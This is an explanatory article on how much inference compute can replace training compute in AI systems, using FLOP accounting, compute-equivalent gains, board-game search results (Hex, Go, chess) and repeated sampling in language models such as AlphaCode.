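# Exchange rates between training compute and inference compute as a measure of what an AI enhancement is worth

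## What does it mean to exchange training compute for inference compute?

Training compute is the computation used to produce an AI model, and inference compute is the computation the model uses each time it runs. Within limits, one can replace the other, so a model trained with less compute can match one trained with more if it uses more compute per task. The exchange rate is the amount of extra inference compute needed to replace a given amount of training compute while keeping performance the same. Measuring what an improvement to a finished model is worth requires this rate, because many improvements work by making the model compute more per task.

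*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested language models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that a model must carry out by typing commands into a computer's command line. GLM-5.2, a large model, solved 62.3% of the tasks with one attempt at each. The much smaller Tmax-9B solved 31.5% with one attempt, but with 32 independent attempts per task it solved 61.8% at least once, nearly the same as GLM-5.2's score.

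The score for 32 attempts counts a task as solved if any attempt passes the benchmark's grader, but a user with a new task usually has no such grader. When Tmax-9B had to judge its own attempts and pick one, it recovered 44% of the difference between picking at random and picking perfectly, for a score of about 45%. That is still well above 31.5%, and the gain came entirely from running the same model more. To work out how much compute the gain took, and how much training it replaced, we need to measure both kinds of compute in the same unit.

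### Counting the compute

Compute is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. A language model consists mostly of a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts. It reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Let N be the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model processes in training.

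To process one token, a model multiplies some value by nearly every parameter and adds each product to a running sum. This calculation, called a forward pass, takes about 2N FLOP for a model with N parameters. A finished model runs only forward passes, so generating each token also takes about 2N FLOP. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how the error would change with each parameter and with each layer's inputs. The result for a layer's inputs is then used in the calculations for the layer before it. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* shows that each of these two calculations takes as much compute as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4 FLOP per parameter for each token. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND FLOP in total.

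Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹¹ = 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. That is 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that EleutherAI's *Transformer math* gives for compute-optimal training, which means choosing the model size and amount of data that yield the best model for a given training compute. Generating an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10¹³ FLOP, so training takes as much compute as generating 600 million answers.

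The developer uses the 1.2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute only once, however many people use the model, so the training compute per answer falls as the model gives more answers. But every question requires new inference compute. If the model writes 100 answers to each question and somebody picks the best, each question takes 100 times as much inference compute, and after six million questions inference has used as much compute as training. The same technique can therefore be worthwhile for a laboratory with a few hundred hard problems but too expensive for a popular service. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees that the cost of inference recurs with every use, but argues that the dollar price of reaching a given capability falls quickly, so the burden may not last.

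Both approximations assume that the parameters account for nearly all of the arithmetic, and that each token passes through all of them. The second assumption is false for some models, such as GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters but uses only 40 billion for any one token. For these models, N should be the number of parameters used per token. The first assumption fails on long texts, because a model also compares each new token with the ones before it. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) puts the compute per token at 2 × (N + 2 × layers × width × context length), where width is the number of values that represent a token inside the model and context length is the number of tokens so far. For a model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the second term is about a quarter of N at 8,000 tokens. At 100,000 tokens, which software agents do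 reach, it is more than three times N.

Many recent models go through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes practice answers and learns from their scores, so part of the training is itself inference. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to write each practice token, another for a reference model to evaluate it, and the usual 6N to learn from it, about 10N in all. This still counts as training compute because the developer performs this computation only once.

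### The compute-equivalent gain

Prompting a model to reason in steps, letting it search, or having it write many answers and choosing among them are all enhancements: techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training to improve its performance. Comparing them is awkward, because five points on one benchmark may reflect a much larger advance than five points on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed training compute as the common currency. Their compute-equivalent gain, or CEG, takes four steps:

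1. Train a model compute-optimally with training compute C, and measure its performance p without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model with the same training compute C and with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ that a model would need to reach p* without the enhancement, again with compute-optimal training.
4. Divide. The CEG is C′/C.

One of their estimates uses PaLM, a family of language models that Google trained on 780 billion tokens each. On a benchmark of school mathematics problems, prompting the 62-billion-parameter PaLM to reason step by step improved its score more than moving up to the 540-billion-parameter PaLM did. Training compute is estimated as 6ND and D is the same for both models, so the ratio of their training compute equals the ratio of their sizes, which gives a CEG of about 9.

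The estimate of 9 is rough. The enhanced model outscored the larger one, so 9 is too low on that count. But the larger model was trained on fewer than 1.5 tokens per parameter, far below 20, and a better balance of size and data would have reached its score with less compute, which makes 9 too high. Davidson and colleagues, who worked from published scores and ran no experiments, say they lack high confidence in any single estimate. A CEG also applies only to a particular task. For Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, they estimate a CEG of more than 20 on factual questions and 1, meaning no gain, on translation.

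None of the four steps includes inference cost. Two enhancements that raise the score by the same amount have the same CEG, even if one leaves the cost of running the model unchanged and the other multiplies it by 100. (Davidson and colleagues estimate running costs in a separate column.) CEG is a reasonable measure for someone who only wants to know what a model could be made to do, perhaps to judge whether it is dangerous. A buyer also needs to know how much the gain adds to the cost of running the model, which the exchange rate takes into account.

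### The exchange rate

On a chart with training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute per task on the vertical axis, all the combinations that score, say, 60% on some benchmark form an equal-performance curve. The curve slopes downward because a model with more training needs less inference to reach the same score. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal factors, and a factor of ten is one order of magnitude (OOM). The steepness of the curve is the exchange rate r, the number of OOMs of extra inference compute that replace one OOM of training compute. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* defines the same quantity in economic terms, as the elasticity of inference compute with respect to training compute.

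If a model is trained with a tenth of the compute, matching the original performance takes ten times the inference compute at r = 1 and a hundred times at r = 2. Some authors quote the inverse, 1/r. Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, writes that one order of magnitude (OOM) of inference often improves performance as much as 0.5 to 1 OOM of initial training, which corresponds to r between 1 and 2.

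In the simplest model that has such a rate, each kind of compute contributes to performance in proportion to its logarithm:

performance = a · log₁₀(training compute) + b · log₁₀(inference compute)

If each order of magnitude (OOM) of training compute adds a points and each OOM of inference compute adds b points, then making up for the loss of one OOM of training takes a/b OOMs of inference. The exchange rate r is therefore a/b at every score and every scale, and the equal-performance curves are parallel straight lines on logarithmic axes. This model is crude but has some support. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 agents to play the board game Hex and found that the trade-off was linear in the logarithms. Ten times the training compute replaced about 15 times the compute during play, a rate of 1.18.

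The model also links the rate to the CEG. Let an enhancement multiply inference compute per task by m, its inference multiple. Performance rises by b · log₁₀(m). To get the same rise from training, one would have to multiply training compute by a factor whose logarithm, times a, equals b · log₁₀(m). That factor is the CEG, and solving for it gives

CEG = m^(1/r)

With r = 1.5 and m = 100, two OOMs of inference buy 2/1.5 = 1.33 OOMs of training, a CEG of about 22. "As good as 22 times the training compute" and "100 times as expensive to run" are then descriptions of one and the same enhancement, and the technique has achieved nothing beyond what the going rate would lead one to expect from that much extra computation. The result depends heavily on r:

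| Inference multiple m | CEG at r = 1 | CEG at r = 1.2 | CEG at r = 1.5 | CEG at r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.8 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 46 | 22 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 316 | 100 | 32 |

### Where the straight line bends

No real benchmark behaves like this for long. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is correct, which researchers call pass@k, is 1 − 0.99^k. One attempt gives 1%, ten give 9.6%, a hundred give 63%, and a thousand give 99.996%. The first OOM of extra inference adds about 9 percentage points, the second 54, the third 37, and any further OOM almost nothing. Pass@k plotted against the logarithm of k is an S-shaped curve that flattens near 0% and 100%.

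Jones found the same shape in Hex, where an agent's strength followed an S-curve as its search during play grew. The curve levelled off at perfect play. Inference compute also had a floor, because an agent must search at least one position, and once it searches only one, further training cannot reduce its inference compute. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) built diminishing returns into a formula for language models. The error is the sum of a constant and three terms, which shrink as model size N, training data D and the number of samples k grow, respectively. More samples shrink only the last term, so each further OOM of sampling reduces the error by less, and the error due to a small model or too little data stays the same.

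Equal-performance curves therefore look more like an L than a straight line. They are steep where training compute is scarce and flat where it is plentiful, with a range in between where exchanging one kind of compute for the other is practical. According to Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns*, that range often spans a few orders of magnitude.

A bent curve has no single exchange rate. The marginal rate is the slope at one point, and the average rate is the slope of a straight line between two points. Suppose that replacing a first OOM of training takes 1 OOM of inference and that replacing a second takes 2. The average over both is 1.5, but the marginal rate is already higher and still rising, so 1.5 OOMs of inference won't be enough to replace a third. The average rate is the right figure for an enhancement that somebody has already measured from end to end, but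 deciding whether to push further requires the marginal rate.

### Two ways of counting the extra inference

How much more inference did Tmax-9B use in its 32 attempts? Compared with Tmax-9B trying once, 32 times as much, or 1.5 OOMs. Compared with GLM-5.2 trying once, far less. A token from Tmax-9B passes through 9 billion parameters and a token from GLM-5.2 through 40 billion, so if the attempts are equally long, the ratio is 32 × 9/40, about 7, or 0.86 OOM. Call these the same-model count and the larger-model count. (Neither yields an exchange rate here, because that would also take the training compute of both models, which Suvarna and colleagues do not report.)

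The logarithmic model leaves out this difference because it treats training and inference compute as independent. In practice, extra training compute usually goes partly into a larger model, which uses more compute per token. Roberts and colleagues note that model size and data should grow at similar rates under compute-optimal training, so each grows roughly as the square root of training compute. For the enhancement with m = 100 and a CEG of 22, the matching larger model has 22 times the training compute, is about 4.6 times the size, and uses 4.6 times as much compute per token. Compared with that model, the enhancement uses only 100/4.6, or 22 times, the inference compute, so the same-model rate of 1.5 corresponds to a larger-model rate of 1.0.

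In general, if both models are compute-optimal, the larger-model rate is lower by half an order of magnitude (OOM) for each OOM of extra training compute. If the extra training compute went entirely into data, the two rates would be equal, and if it went entirely into model size, they would differ by a full OOM for each OOM.

Which count is right depends on the question. An operator estimating how an enhancement will change the electricity bill needs the same-model count. A developer deciding whether to train a larger model instead needs the larger-model count, as does anyone comparing the two options at equal total compute. The rate r in the formula m^(1/r) must be the same-model rate, because m is a comparison of a model with itself. If m = 100 and the correct same-model rate is 2.0, the CEG is 10, but using a larger-model rate of 1.5 by mistake gives a CEG of 22.

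Published figures mix the two, and often count something other than FLOP. Brown and colleagues plotted the share of problems solved against the number of samples, and then against total inference FLOP, which accounts for the larger model using more compute per sample. For the same inference FLOP, an 8-billion-parameter model solved a larger share of problems than its 70-billion-parameter relative on three of four tasks.

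Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, measured inference in tokens. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300. The paper gives a rate of 1.4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of inference per OOM of training, but the ratio of those two token counts is 14.4, or 1.16 OOMs. A larger model also takes more compute to produce each token. If the two groups differed in size by a factor of about 3.2, as compute-optimal models would, the ratio in FLOP would be 4.5, or 0.66 OOMs. Replacing one OOM of training would then take somewhat more than one OOM of inference measured in tokens, but well under one measured in FLOP.

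## How much search replaces how much training in board games?

Board games allow an unusually direct measurement of the exchange rate. An operator can change a trained program's inference compute by changing how many future positions it examines before each move, and game results measure its strength precisely.

### How an AlphaZero agent chooses a move

AlphaZero is a method for training game-playing programs that Google DeepMind published in 2017. Its close predecessor AlphaGo Zero, which played Go, worked in almost the same way. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe its two parts, a neural network and a Monte Carlo tree search. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each legal move, called the policy, and an estimate of who will win, called the value. The search uses both to look ahead, building a tree of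 positions in four steps:

1. Start at the current position and follow moves down the tree, taking the move with the highest selection score each time.
2. On reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, add it as a new node and run the network on it once.
3. Carry the resulting value back up the path, updating the average value and the visit count of every move on it.
4. Repeat until the node budget runs out, then play the move with the most visits.

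The selection score, in the form that Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, gives, is

score = Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the move's average value so far, P its probability under the policy, n the number of visits to the move, N the number of visits to the position it starts from, and c a constant, here 1.5. Suppose a position has had 100 visits. A move with P = 0.6, Q = 0.10 and 80 visits scores 0.10 + 0.11 = 0.21. A move with P = 0.1, Q = 0.05 and only 4 visits scores 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35, so the search examines the neglected move next. If it turns out badly, its Q falls and the visits go elsewhere.

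Each new node takes one run of the network, so an 800-node search uses about 800 times the inference compute of a one-node search, which plays the move that the policy ranks highest. Because nothing in the network depends on the number of nodes, an operator can train an agent with 64 nodes per move and have it play with 512, or with one.

Training uses the same search. The agent plays against itself, and the network learns to predict the winner of each game and to match the search's visit counts. Since the search usually finds better moves than the policy alone, each round of training gives the network some of the search's advantage, and the next search starts from a stronger network. Most of the training compute goes into playing these games. The agents trained in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) used about 2,000 forward passes for every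 backward pass.

### The rate in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagons, each trying to connect two opposite sides. One always succeeds, so there are no draws. Jones trained the roughly 200 agents on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved about 2,800 snapshots of them during training.

Jones rated the snapshots in Elo. A player rated d points above its opponent is expected to score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available points, which is 76% for a lead of 200 and 91% for a lead of 400. Elo ratings are normally only relative, but Jones anchored them to perfect play, so an agent's rating shows how far it is from perfect. Strength rose in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, and *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that the slope was the same on every board size. Neumann and Gros's reading of the data implies that each tenfold increase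 in training compute added about 520 Elo.

All of these agents searched 64 nodes per move in training. To measure the exchange rate, Jones varied the 9×9 agents' search during play from 1 node to 512 and found the smallest combinations of training and inference compute that reached each level of strength. These combinations gave the rate of 1.18 from the previous section (about 15 times the inference compute replaces ten times the training compute), which held until the search was down to a single node. Conversely, one OOM of inference replaces 0.85 OOM of training.

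According to *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which reuses Jones's data, the inference axis is the number of nodes multiplied by the FLOP per node, about 4.12 million for a network with two layers of 128 units. Larger networks take more FLOP per node. Agents along an equal-performance curve can differ in size, so 1.18 is a larger-model rate in the terms of the previous section, and the same-model rate is probably higher.

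Neumann and Gros found that the best network size grew as training compute to the power 0.62 in Connect Four and 0.63 in Pentago, a game of lining up five stones on a board whose quadrants rotate. If the Hex agents followed the same pattern, the same-model rate would be about 1.18 + 0.62 = 1.8, which is a rough upper estimate. The rate would stay at 1.18 if the better-trained agents were no larger. The compute-equivalent gain from a hundredfold larger search is about 50 times the training compute at a rate of 1.18, but only 13 times at 1.8.

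### Does searching one position explain the trade?

Jones suggests that a search during play needs to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the network on every position that might arise.

An experiment in chess supports this. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried to train a network to reproduce the results of search without searching. They had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, evaluate every legal move in about 530 million positions from human games, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations, which would have taken 8,864 days on one processor. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these evaluations.

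The transformer reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. In a tournament among programs, though, it rated 2,299, against 2,711 for the version of Stockfish that had produced its training data. That version needs about 1.5 seconds to evaluate all the moves in a position. Producing the training data therefore took as much search as playing 530 million moves, and the network trained on it was still 412 Elo weaker than Stockfish.

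So covering all positions takes far more compute than searching one. This explains why training needs so much compute, but it doesn't determine the exchange rate, which is the slope of the equal-performance curve on logarithmic axes. Suppose training has to cover a million positions where search covers one, and so takes a million times as much compute for the same improvement. That constant factor shifts the curve sideways without changing its slope. The slope depends on how much strength each further tenfold increase in training or search compute adds, which has to be measured separately for each game and agent.

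### Why the trade ends near perfect play

*Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) estimates how far training compute and inference compute can be traded for each other using several techniques, including tree search. It counts a trade as efficient while the marginal rate is better than 6 to 1. For tree search, as Epoch AI reproduces the result, the efficient range covers at most 1.6 orders of magnitude of training compute and 1.6 of inference compute, and it suddenly shrinks towards zero as the agent approaches perfect play.

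A ceiling on performance causes this shrinkage, because search can only replace training that would still have improved the agent. For example, an agent might gain 500 Elo from each OOM of training and 425 from each OOM of search, so 1.18 OOMs of search replace one OOM of training. If the agent is 800 Elo short of perfect play, search can in principle replace at most 1.6 OOMs of training, since that much training would already make it perfect. The limit falls to 0.4 OOM at 200 Elo short and 0.1 OOM at 50, and search beyond what perfect play requires adds no Elo.

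The shrinkage is sudden because strength shows little sign of leveling off until it is close to the ceiling. In Connect Four, Neumann and Gros found that strength grew linearly with the logarithm of network size until the agents were within about 10 Elo of perfect play. An exchange rate estimated from that linear range would not show where it stops applying.

The trade also has a limit at the other end, because a search must use at least one node. In Hex, cutting the search from 512 nodes to one reduces inference compute by 2.7 OOMs for a network of fixed size. At a rate of 1.18, that would correspond to 2.3 OOMs of training, which is above Villalobos and Atkinson's range and suggests that the straight line doesn't hold across all tree sizes.

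### Go and chess

Search adds more strength in Go than in any of the chess programs below. The final version of AlphaGo Zero rated 5,185 when it searched for five seconds per move. Without search, the same network played its top-ranked move and rated 3,055. By the Elo formula, the 2,130-point gap means the network alone would score about one point in 210,000 games against the version with search. Silver and colleagues report that an earlier, smaller version ran 1,600 search simulations in 0.4 seconds, so the final version probably ran between 10,000 and 20,000 in five seconds. The gain is therefore roughly 500 Elo for each tenfold increase in search.

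DeepMind did not train a network to reach 5,185 Elo without search, so AlphaGo Zero's ratings with and without search do not give an exchange rate. A comparison with AlphaGo Fan, the 2015 program that beat the European champion, does show training replacing search. AlphaGo Zero's network alone came within 89 Elo of AlphaGo Fan, which used a search spread over 176 graphics processors. But AlphaGo Zero also had a better design and training method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training compute.

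Three studies also tested search in chess. Ruoss and colleagues rated AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same method, with and without a search of 400 nodes. Braun trained a network with 6.3 million parameters through self-play in 2.5 days, for $43 in computer rental, and tested it with up to 100,000 searches per move. In *Efficient Thinking*, a white paper posted on a computer chess forum, Alsakka (2026) varied only the search for a network with 3.45 million parameters trained on Stockfish's evaluations. The table converts their results to Elo per OOM of search. The ratings come from different pools of opponents, so only differences within a program are meaningful.

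| Program | Searches per move | Elo | Gain per OOM of search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (Ruoss and colleagues) | 1 to 400 | 1,777 to 2,470 | 266 |
| Leela Chess Zero (Ruoss and colleagues) | 1 to 400 | 2,292 to 2,858 | 218 |
| Braun's network | 1 to 100 | 1,658 to 2,456 | 399 |
| Braun's network | 100 to 1,000 | 2,456 to 2,925 | 469 |
| Braun's network | 1,000 to 10,000 | 2,925 to 3,114 | 189 |
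| Braun's network | 10,000 to 100,000 | 3,114 to 3,251 | 137 |
| Alsakka's network | 1 to 800 | 2,448 to 2,734 | 99 |
| Alsakka's network | 800 to 12,800 | 2,734 to 2,967 | 194 |

In Braun's tests, the gain per OOM fell by more than two thirds between the second step and the last. Draws may explain part of this drop, since they keep ratings close together and become common when both sides play well. Against the most evenly matched opponents, draws rose from 24% of games without search to 56% at the deepest setting. Braun also let the deeper searches examine several positions at once, which saves time but can weaken the choice of moves.

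Alsakka's measurements also include the training side, so they yield a rate. Training on eight times as much data added about 90 Elo, or 100 per OOM, while each OOM of search beyond 800 nodes added 194. Replacing one OOM of training therefore took only about 0.5 OOM of inference, less than half the figure for Hex. (The extra training went into data and not into a larger network, so the same-model and larger-model rates coincide.)

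The rate is probably low because training was reaching diminishing returns. In a series of runs with a different network, Alsakka found that each doubling of the data added between 80 and 93 Elo at first, but the last doubling, to 375 million positions, added only 29. When further training adds little, a small amount of search can replace it, so the exchange rate depends as much on how far training has progressed as on the game.

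The measurement is also imprecise. Alsakka's ratings have errors of roughly 90 Elo either way, which at 194 Elo per OOM corresponds to almost a threefold difference in search. In one example he gives, this imprecision made a modified search seem to match the ordinary one while running 4.8 times as fast. When the two played thousands of games against each other, the modified search was about 200 Elo weaker at equal numbers of searches.

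### Can a small network search its way up to a larger one?

Braun tested this by training small networks to imitate larger ones. One student had 13.2 times fewer parameters than its teacher and played equally well when it ran 850 searches per move and the teacher ran 64. That is 13.3 times as many searches, so the two did about the same amount of arithmetic. On real hardware, however, the student completed only 186 searches in the time the teacher took for 64, and with 186 it was 166 Elo weaker.

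Replacing network size with search takes relatively more arithmetic at higher levels of play. Braun's final student, with 13.4 times fewer parameters than the full network, rated 2,697 with 10,000 searches and 2,873 with 100,000. Interpolating between the full network's ratings suggests that it reaches the same two levels with about 330 and 780 searches. The student therefore used about 2.3 times as much arithmetic at the lower level and nearly 10 times as much at the higher one. Even with 100,000 searches, it was weaker than the full network with 1,000. The students learned from data that a larger network had already produced, so these figures compare search with network size and leave out some of the training compute.

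Neumann and Gros found a similar pattern in Connect Four when they gave fully trained agents of different sizes the same inference compute per move. The smallest networks could search up to 100 times as many nodes as the largest, yet playing strength still rose with size over much of the range. It stopped rising when the networks became so large that the compute budget allowed too few searches.

A better network can also remain useful at very large search sizes. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new network design gained Leela Chess Zero about 112 Elo at both 160,000 and 320,000 searches per move. If search could find everything the better network supplied, the gain should have begun to shrink when search doubled. But a doubling is only 0.3 OOM, so this is a weak test of the logarithmic model's assumption that the gains from the network and from search simply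 add up.

Playing without search does not always save inference compute. Ruoss and colleagues' searchless transformer evaluates each legal move separately, about 30 in a typical chess position. Each evaluation puts 79 tokens through 270 million parameters, so running the network afresh for every move takes about 30 × 79 × 2 × 270 million = 1.3 trillion FLOP. AlphaZero's network has 27.6 million parameters and applies most of them at each of the 64 squares, so a search with 400 network evaluations takes about 1.4 trillion FLOP. The transformer thus uses roughly as much inference compute as AlphaZero with search, but its rating was 171 Elo lower.

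### What may not carry over to language

Search is unusually effective in board games partly because the rules are exact, so a program can work out the position after any sequence of moves without error. Players also have few moves to choose from, at most 81 on a 9×9 Hex board and about 30 in a typical chess position. A language model, by contrast, chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step. When it reasons about the effects of a new drug or a change in the law, it has no set of rules for computing what happens next, so errors in its predictions can accumulate as it looks further ahead.

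Games also end with a clear result, which gives the network a reliable target for its value estimates. In one of Braun's earlier training runs, some games had no such result. To keep noisy positions from very long endgames from dominating the training data, Braun left many of them out and searched them less. Braun also stopped games that went on too long and labeled them with the network's own estimate from a shallow search. The network then became worse at finishing won games, so more games went unfinished and more of the training data had unreliable labels. At the worst point, 27–32% of games reached the length limit and 36–38% of new training positions had an estimated result. The network recovered after Braun restored the endgames, used a full search for the estimates, and made several other changes.

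Self-play also depends on that reliable result. Self-play supplies unlimited new training data against an opponent of the right strength, and it lets an agent turn its own searches into better training targets. It can fail at small scale even in chess. Alsakka, working with two computers, could not use it to improve a network beyond what the network had learned from Stockfish. Most writing has no such result. Formal proofs and computer programs with good tests come closest, because a machine can check whether an attempt succeeded. For these tasks, a language model can use extra inference compute without a search tree, by making many attempts and keeping one that passes.

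## How much training can sampling many answers replace?

Repeated sampling means having a language model attempt the same problem many times and keeping one of the answers. It is about the simplest way to use extra inference compute, but it requires a way to pick a right answer from the wrong ones, and how much training it can replace depends heavily on how well that selection works.

### The survey and its rule of thumb

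The usual source for exchange rates outside board games is the survey that Villalobos and Atkinson published in July 2023. They examined five techniques, including tree search, and drew equal-performance curves on logarithmic axes for four of them. They count a trade as efficient up to a ratio of 6 to 1 in orders of magnitude. This limit is lenient, since a developer at that ratio would use a million times the inference compute to avoid a tenfold increase in training compute.

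The table lists the largest amounts of training and inference compute that each technique can exchange within that limit, as Epoch AI reproduces them. The fourth column is the average exchange rate over the whole range, calculated by dividing the inference span by the training span.

| Technique | Training span (OOM) | Inference span (OOM) | Average rate | Effect of larger scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
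| Overtraining | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.58 | None |
| Pruning | About 1 | About 1 | About 1 | Slightly wider span |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | 3 | 6 | 2 | Wider span |
| Repeated sampling, costly checking | 1 | 1.45 | 1.45 | None |
| Chain of thought | – | – | – | Unknown |

Developers use overtraining and pruning to reduce inference compute. At its full extent, overtraining takes 16 times the training compute and cuts the compute for each use of the model to a fifth. Pruning deletes parameters that contribute little to a trained model's output. The pruned model takes less compute to run but performs somewhat worse, so reaching a given score requires starting from a model with more training. There are no figures for chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, because in 2023 people mostly either used it or did not, which gives too few points to plot a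 curve.

When a machine can test every answer and a wrong one does no harm, sampling can replace three orders of magnitude (OOMs) of training compute with six OOMs of additional inference compute. When only a few answers can be properly tested, sampling can replace only one OOM of training, with 1.45 OOMs of inference. The average is higher in the first case, at two OOMs of inference per OOM of training, probably because developers who can test every answer can keep sampling after each further OOM of inference starts to replace less training.

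The survey's rule of thumb is that each technique can save about one order of magnitude (OOM) of either kind of compute in exchange for somewhat more than one OOM of the other. The token counts for reasoning models that Ruiloba Portilla published in 2026 fit this rule, working out to 1.16 OOMs of inference compute per OOM of training compute.

Combining techniques can save more compute than using one alone. Villalobos and Atkinson found cases in which two techniques together saved as much as the sum of their separate savings, but they regard these as exceptions. Techniques that work by the same mechanism interfere with each other. For instance, overtraining and pruning both save inference compute by reducing the number of parameters, and fewer parameters can be removed from a model that is already small. Overtraining and tree search work differently and combine well. Since few techniques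 are that different, Villalobos and Atkinson expect a third to add little. They estimate, by judgement rather than measurement, that a combination can save at most 2 to 3 OOMs.

They make an exception for tasks whose answers are easy to check, where the combined trade might span six or more orders of magnitude of inference compute. They expect few economically important tasks to qualify, because easy checking usually requires a concrete goal inside a formal system. They suggest hacking and chip design as possible examples.

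A model's current position on the curve also matters, since a developer can gain nothing more from a technique already used to its limit. In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson placed GPT-3, PaLM and Chinchilla near the middle of the combined tradeoff. None of the three used overtraining or pruning, which could have reduced the compute needed per answer, or search or chain of thought, which could have raised their scores. Villalobos and Atkinson expected companies to make widely used models cheap to run, and expected more capable, more expensive versions of the same models to reach only a few users.

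### AlphaCode: a thousand times the samples, thirty-three times the compute

The survey's example of costly checking is AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that writes programs for programming contests. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes how it chooses what to submit:

1. Generate up to a million programs for a problem, half in Python and half in C++.
2. Run each on the example tests in the problem statement. About 99% fail, and the system discards them.
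3. Run the survivors on further inputs, which a separate model generates, and group together the programs that behave alike.
4. Submit one program from each of the largest groups, up to ten in all.

The score, written 10@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of the ten submissions passes the hidden tests after the model draws k samples.

DeepMind trained AlphaCode in five sizes. The smallest model has 284 million parameters and was trained on 354 billion tokens, while the 9B model has 8.7 billion parameters and was trained on 1,250 billion tokens. By the 6ND formula, the 9B model took 108 times as much training compute (2.03 OOMs more). It scored 16.9% with a thousand samples per problem, and the published plot of score against samples shows the smallest model scoring higher than that with a million.

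The small model made up for 2.03 OOMs of training by drawing a million samples, compared with the larger model's thousand. Measured in samples, that is 3 OOMs more inference, or 1.48 OOMs of inference per OOM of training. But each of the small model's tokens takes 1/31 as much arithmetic. If the samples are of equal length, it used about 33 times the FLOP, or 1.51 OOMs, and the rate falls to 0.74.

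The survey's 1.45 is so close to the first figure that Villalobos and Atkinson were evidently counting samples, so their rate is a same-model rate. The formula CEG = m^(1/r) requires that kind of rate. When m is 1,000, a rate of 1.48 gives the true gain of 108, while a rate of 0.74 would give about 11,000. A developer choosing between the two models needs the larger-model rate of 0.74, which makes sampling look twice as good as the survey's figure does.

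Two points on a plot are weak evidence, but exact scores for the 9B model and a 1.1B model provide a check. Neither column includes the grouping step.

| Samples per problem | 1B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.4% | 16.9% |
| 10,000 | 17.3% | 22.6% |
| 100,000 | 21.5% | 27.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 24.2% | 30.1% |

The 9B model took about 17 times the training compute of the 1B model, or 1.22 OOMs more. Interpolating between the rows, the 1B model needs about 8,300 samples to match the 16.9% that the 9B model scores with a thousand. That is 0.92 OOM more samples, a rate of 0.75 OOM of samples per OOM of training compute. To match 22.6%, it needs about 255,000 samples against 10,000, a rate of 1.15. It does not reach 27.1% even with a million samples. If its score kept rising at the pace of its last tenfold increase in samples, it would need more than ten million against the 9B model's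 100,000, a rate of about 1.7. Each of the 1B model's samples takes only about an eighth as much compute, so the three rates in FLOP are lower, at 0.02, 0.42 and nearly 1. The 1B model therefore needs about the same compute per problem as the 9B model to match the lowest score, but would need about 15 times as much to match the highest. An average of 1.45 does not show how much the rate varies with the score.

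Better selection can also replace sampling. With grouping, the 1B model scored 24.1% from 100,000 samples, about what it scored from a million without grouping. Grouping made no difference at a thousand samples, because about ten of the thousand programs pass the example tests and the system can submit them all.

Davidson and colleagues estimate that six techniques for choosing among AlphaCode's candidates give a compute-equivalent gain of about 6 while using less than twice the inference compute. At the survey's rate of 1.45, doubling the number of samples gives a gain of 1.6. So a developer who has already drawn thousands of samples gets more from choosing well among them than from drawing twice as many.

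### What one problem's odds say about the rate

The exchange rate for repeated sampling follows from the odds of success. If one attempt solves a problem with probability p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a small model has p = 0.02 on some problem and a larger model has p = 0.2. The small model matches a single try by the larger one when 1 − 0.98^k = 0.2, which gives

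k = ln(0.8) / ln(0.98) = 11.05

About 11 tries by the small model thus replace one by the larger model. If the larger model had ten times the training compute, the exchange rate is 1.04 when measured in samples. If the larger model is also 3.2 times the size, as compute-optimal training would make it, the small model's 11 tries use 3.5 times as many FLOP as the larger model's one, and the exchange rate is 0.54 when measured in FLOP.

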